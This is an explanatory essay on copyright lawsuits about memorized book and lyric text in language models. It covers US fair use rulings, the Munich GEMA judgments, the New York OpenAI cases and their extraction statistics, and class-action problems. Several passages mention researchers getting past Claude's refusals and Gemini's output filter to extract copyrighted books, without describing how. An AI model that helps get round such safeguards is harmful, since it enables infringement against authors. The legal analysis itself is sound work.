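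Even if the answer to either question is yes, the developer may still win, because US law permits some unauthorized copying as fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. A use is transformative if it has a new purpose or character and does not simply replace the original. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search engine that showed readers only short snippets. Developers compare training to that project. The comparison is weaker if a model outputs whole chapters, which some users might read instead of buying the book.

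### Two rulings without copied text

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that companies had made fair use of books by training models on them. The authors who sued did not show in either case that a model had given users substantial passages from their books.

The first ruling, Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, concerned books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites or bought and scanned. Alsup assumed that the models had memorized the authors' books, but this did not help the authors, because they did not claim that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy, and Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its users. He noted that the case would be different if users had seen infringing outputs. Alsup ruled against Anthropic over its library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

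Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already on the market at the time, and the January 2026 study later showed that the model's safeguards could fail. But none of the four books it reproduced almost completely was by the authors in *Bartz*.

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a suit by thirteen authors. Llama had produced no more than 50 words from any of their books, even with prompts designed to make it recite them. Chhabria thought that training on books without permission would often be illegal, mainly because the resulting models could flood the market with competing works. But he wrote that judges "must decide cases based on the evidence presented by the parties", and he found that these authors had presented too little evidence.

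Later tests extracted much more text by at least one of the thirteen plaintiffs, Ta-Nehisi Coates. Llama reproduced over 10,000 words of his essay "The Case for Reparations", which is reprinted in his book *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The later tests could extract hardly any of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which agrees with the court record. *Kadrey* did not establish that Llama doesn't memorize books, but better tests would not necessarily have helped every plaintiff.

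### Munich and London

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a suit against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court held that the lyrics were present in the models' weights and that their presence there was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights contain only numbers from which the program computes probabilities. The judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. Researchers also consider a long match unlikely to be a coincidence.

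OpenAI relied on a European exception for text and data mining, which allows copying in order to analyse works. The court ruled that memorizing a song goes beyond analysing it. It also found that the outputs infringed copyright and that OpenAI, not the users who typed the requests, was responsible for them. The judgment was not final when the court announced it, because OpenAI could still appeal.

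A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

The Munich court confirmed its view in July 2026, when GEMA won a second case, against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) quotes a law firm's summary that lists "reproduction through memorisation in the model" as one of four infringements. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file. They also applied US fair use law to the training, which had taken place in the United States, and decided against Suno. The company has to pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026).

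The Freelance reads this as a direct contradiction of the London ruling, but the conflict may be smaller. The London judge accepted that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's photographs, whereas GEMA could show that the model reproduced songs. A London court might rule less favorably on a model that has been shown to have memorized a work.

### When is a model a copy?

US copyright law defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in fixed form, "by any method now known or later developed". People must be able to perceive or reproduce the work from it, if necessary with a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model fits this definition for any work it has memorized, because the weights are stored on a disk, they don't change between uses, and a computer can produce the work from them. Rijo notes that the US Copyright Office cited Cooper and Grimmelmann in a May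 2025 report when it said that a very specific learned pattern is simply the memorized text.

Lemley and Cooper are less sure that judges will follow the definition so closely. Copyright law has never had to deal with an object that might or might not produce a work when someone uses it, and they find the statute and earlier cases of little help. They therefore predict a functional test, under which a model contains a copy only of those works that are straightforward to extract. (Cooper co-wrote both papers. The earlier one is about what the definition means, and the later one is mostly a forecast.)

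Lemley and Cooper call that outcome unsatisfying as policy and propose changes to the law. If ease of extraction decides whether a model is a copy, a company could stop its model from being one by adding a better filter, without changing any weights. If somebody then found a way around the filter, the model would presumably become a copy again.

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University who supports neither side in the New York litigation, wants judges to look mainly at what reaches the public. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he writes that transformativeness "is measured by outputs under realistic conditions". He relies on two decades of rulings on technologies such as plagiarism detectors and book search, which copy whole works to analyse them. Judges generally allowed the copying because the author's expression did not reach a new audience and the market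 for the originals did not suffer much. On this view, the contents of the weights would matter little to fair use unless people actually receive the text.

The Supreme Court has also told judges to consider the harm if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. A plaintiff could therefore argue that copied text matters even if few people receive it today. Sag's approach also doesn't settle whether the model is a copy, since a model could be a copy and still be lawful.

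### What the companies say about copies

In 2023, OpenAI and Google told the Copyright Office that their models hold no copies of the training data. The Munich court rejected that position, and Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument contradicts it for any work a model has memorized. Under the functional test, a model could hold a copy of *1984* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Sag's approach to fair use doesn't depend on whether models hold copies.

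OpenAI's account has become more detailed. In the authors' case, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) still includes the sentence that a model "does not store any particular excerpt of training data during pretraining". Three pages later, OpenAI explains that a model may encode specific text sequences, which researchers call memorization, and may then continue a memorized passage word for word. It calls this highly atypical and attributes it to passages that many websites quote.

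Both statements can be accurate if "store" means keeping a separate file. The dispute is then about whether the way a text is encoded matters under copyright law, as long as someone can retrieve it.

### The cases in New York

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025, a judicial panel combined a dozen such cases before Stein. In early September 2026, both sides asked him to decide the main questions without a trial.

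Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on three kinds of copying: downloading books from pirate sites, making further copies for training, and passing copies on, the details of which are redacted. The plaintiffs also say that training encoded their word choice, turns of phrase and characters in the models. But the harm they emphasize comes from new, machine-written books that compete with theirs, and that argument does not require the new books to contain any copied sentences. They also assert that the models reproduce their material to users, but the public version of the brief redacts nearly all the evidence for this. Stein could probably rule on the motion without deciding whether a model is a copy.

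PayAuthors reports that the news publishers' motion also covers only training. According to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026), the publishers argue that AI answers replace their work by giving readers what they would otherwise get from the publishers' sites.

In early September, the US Justice Department supported OpenAI's position on training. Sag notes that the department wants courts to treat training separately from any infringing text a model may later produce. If Judge Stein agrees, extraction results could support a claim over a particular output but would do little to show that the training was unlawful.

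On November 6, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Publishers, Hollywood unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz supported the plaintiffs. Technology associations, libraries and the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported the defendants. A few days earlier, Albanese (2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*) had counted 52 briefs, with 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and 8 neutral. The parties' last briefs were also due on November 6, with oral argument to follow. As of mid-November, Stein had not ruled.

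### How often ChatGPT users receive copied text

OpenAI had to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations. It had objected that conversations without any of the plaintiffs' text were irrelevant, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang disagreed, and Stein upheld her decision. According to National Law Review, such conversations can still be relevant to fair use because they may show how ChatGPT affects the market for the works.

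Experts for both sides then searched for copied passages. These are the counts OpenAI gives in its two September briefs:

| Works | Who searched | Conversations | Cases found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' books | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% |
| Authors' books | The authors' side | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% |
| News articles | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% |

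Twelve of the 14 book passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. Memorization research conventionally requires about 37 words, so only those two would count as extraction. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, a billion conversations would contain about 700 passages from the authors' books, most of them a sentence or two long.

The second brief, also titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (OpenAI, 2026), gives the rates for news. The lowest is 0.000002 percent, from The Intercept's analysis. Twenty million conversations at that rate would contain less than half a case, so the analysis must have covered a larger set. The rates also depend on whose articles each expert was looking for, so they can't be compared directly.

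The publishers' main complaint is about the sample. In its *Motion for Sanctions* (July 2026), The New York Times accused OpenAI of failing to preserve conversations and violating court orders. The newspaper asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, and to find that the logs contain substantial and systematic copying or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly. Searching the surviving conversations cannot reveal whether the missing ones were different.

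OpenAI's filter against reciting protected text could also have distorted the results. In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million outputs from before it introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The authors' side searched 108 million conversations, exactly the sum of 88 and 20 million, which suggests that the search included this older material. If so, the filter doesn't explain the low rate, because even if all 31 cases came from the older conversations, the rate among those would be about 0.000035 percent, half of what OpenAI's expert found in the sample. This assumes that the two sides counted in roughly the same way.

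Copying therefore seems to have been very rare in ChatGPT conversations, unless the missing logs were quite unusual. This is strong evidence that ChatGPT did not replace the authors' books by reciting them. But the rate is a share of all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with the plaintiffs' works, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT copies text when a user asks for a passage. A low rate also doesn't make an infringing output lawful.

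### Deliberate tests in the same cases

The authors' expert also used more than 5.3 million prompts to try to make OpenAI's models reproduce the books. OpenAI says these prompts were almost entirely passages from the books with instructions to continue them. The longest result was 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI stresses that this is only 0.62 percent of the novel. It is about fifty times the length that researchers accept as evidence of memorization, and far more than the 226 words of the same novel that Ahmed and colleagues got from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is not among the seven models in the lawsuit, which are all older or smaller.

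In the news cases, OpenAI's expert asked the models questions about 710 randomly selected articles and found no copied text in over 68,000 outputs. The expert then tried to force the models to reproduce 19 articles, one from each news outlet. After more than 9,400 prompts, the models had reproduced 2.3 percent of the selected works on average. The publishers' experts recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of theirs. The lawsuits cover 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), and 2.6 percent of that number would be about 280,000.

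OpenAI objects that no ordinary user would think of such techniques. This is a reasonable objection about the market effect, but not about whether the models had memorized the text.

### A brief that cites the January study

In March 2026, three publishing associations and the Authors Guild cited the January 2026 study in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case about song lyrics. In the Association of American Publishers' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), they use the study to answer the argument that training is transformative because the model doesn't retain the works. They say the study "confirms" that texts do not disappear when a model ingests them, and conclude that storing copies is not transformative.

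The study supports the first part of this for some books, but not for texts in general, since most runs recovered little and Ahmed and colleagues didn't test any lyrics. The music publishers would need evidence about their own songs. The second part is a legal argument that no experiment can prove. In *Bartz*, Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models memorized the books and still considered the training transformative.

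The associations also cite two other studies from March 2026: Cooper's work on near-verbatim extraction and the fine-tuning experiments by Liu and colleagues. Sag's brief in New York cites Cooper's open-weight study.

### Refusals, cost and willing models

If the copyright owner of one of the extracted novels sued over the January results, the defendant would probably first point out that the researchers had to get past a refusal. Cooper and Grimmelmann's view is that this can't affect whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a copy, just as an encrypted e-book is still a copy. It might matter under the functional test. Claude's best opening passage for *1984* came on the sixth attempt, which still sounds fairly straightforward. GPT-4.1 took thousands of attempts for some books, though a program made them automatically and at little cost.

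Refusals matter more when the claim is about the output. A company can say that a customer who defeats a safeguard made the copy. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible after users had made simple requests, and its reasoning doesn't easily apply to someone who has worked around a refusal. Having tried to prevent copying also helps a company. OpenAI tells Stein that it removes duplicates from training data, trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filters their output. By Sag's standard of realistic conditions, text obtained by defeating such measures would presumably count for little.

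The cost of extraction is mainly relevant to whether the extracted text could substitute for buying the book. At about $120, Claude's version of the first *Harry Potter* novel could not. Gemini 2.5 Pro's version cost less than a paperback, but it lacks about a quarter of the text. The cost does not affect what is in the weights, so it probably should not determine whether a model counts as a copy.

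Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 are harder to defend because both continued the books when first asked, though the researchers later had to get around Gemini's filter. Grok 3 reproduced about 70 percent of the *Harry Potter* novel after 52 requests to continue, few enough to type by hand. Claude's nearly complete copies are better evidence of memorization, but Grok's output may be more useful in court because it satisfies the functional test more easily than any other result in the study, and xAI could not blame a customer for bypassing a refusal.

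A judge who follows Sag would still want to know whether real customers do this. The low rates from New York come from ChatGPT conversations, so they don't show whether Grok's customers do.

### Why memorization is hard to litigate as a class action

In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people with similar claims. When the class wants money, a US judge generally has to find that the questions its members share outweigh those that differ between them. Claims over pirated downloads fit this requirement well. In *Bartz*, the class consisted of people who owned rights in books on a list of downloaded files, and whether Anthropic was allowed to download them was the same question for every book. The authors suing in New York have also defined their proposed class by copying, as those whose books OpenAI or Microsoft "downloaded or otherwise reproduced".

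Memorization has to be shown for each book and each model. The authors' case involves 212 books and seven models, which makes 1,484 combinations for the named plaintiffs alone. The strength of the evidence would also vary between authors. George R. R. Martin can point to 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*, while for most books the evidence may be a sentence or nothing. Fine-tuned GPT-4o produced no passage longer than 20 words from *The Client* by John Grisham, who is also a plaintiff.

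A judge could limit the class to books that a model has memorized, but would then need to decide how much of a book must be memorized. Copyright law sets no such threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, lowering the threshold from 50 to 10 percent coverage would more than double the number of qualifying books in Cooper and colleagues' sample. Using Liu and colleagues' coverage score would add many more books, but Cooper has warned plaintiffs against relying on it.

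Testing would be expensive for outsiders. The *Bartz* settlement covers nearly half a million books, and testing each one once would cost about $50 million at the January study's average price for Claude. A court might instead order the developer to use the model's weights to measure how much of each book it had memorized, which would be far cheaper. The results would still differ from book to book, so many authors in the class would probably learn that they had no claim based on memorization.
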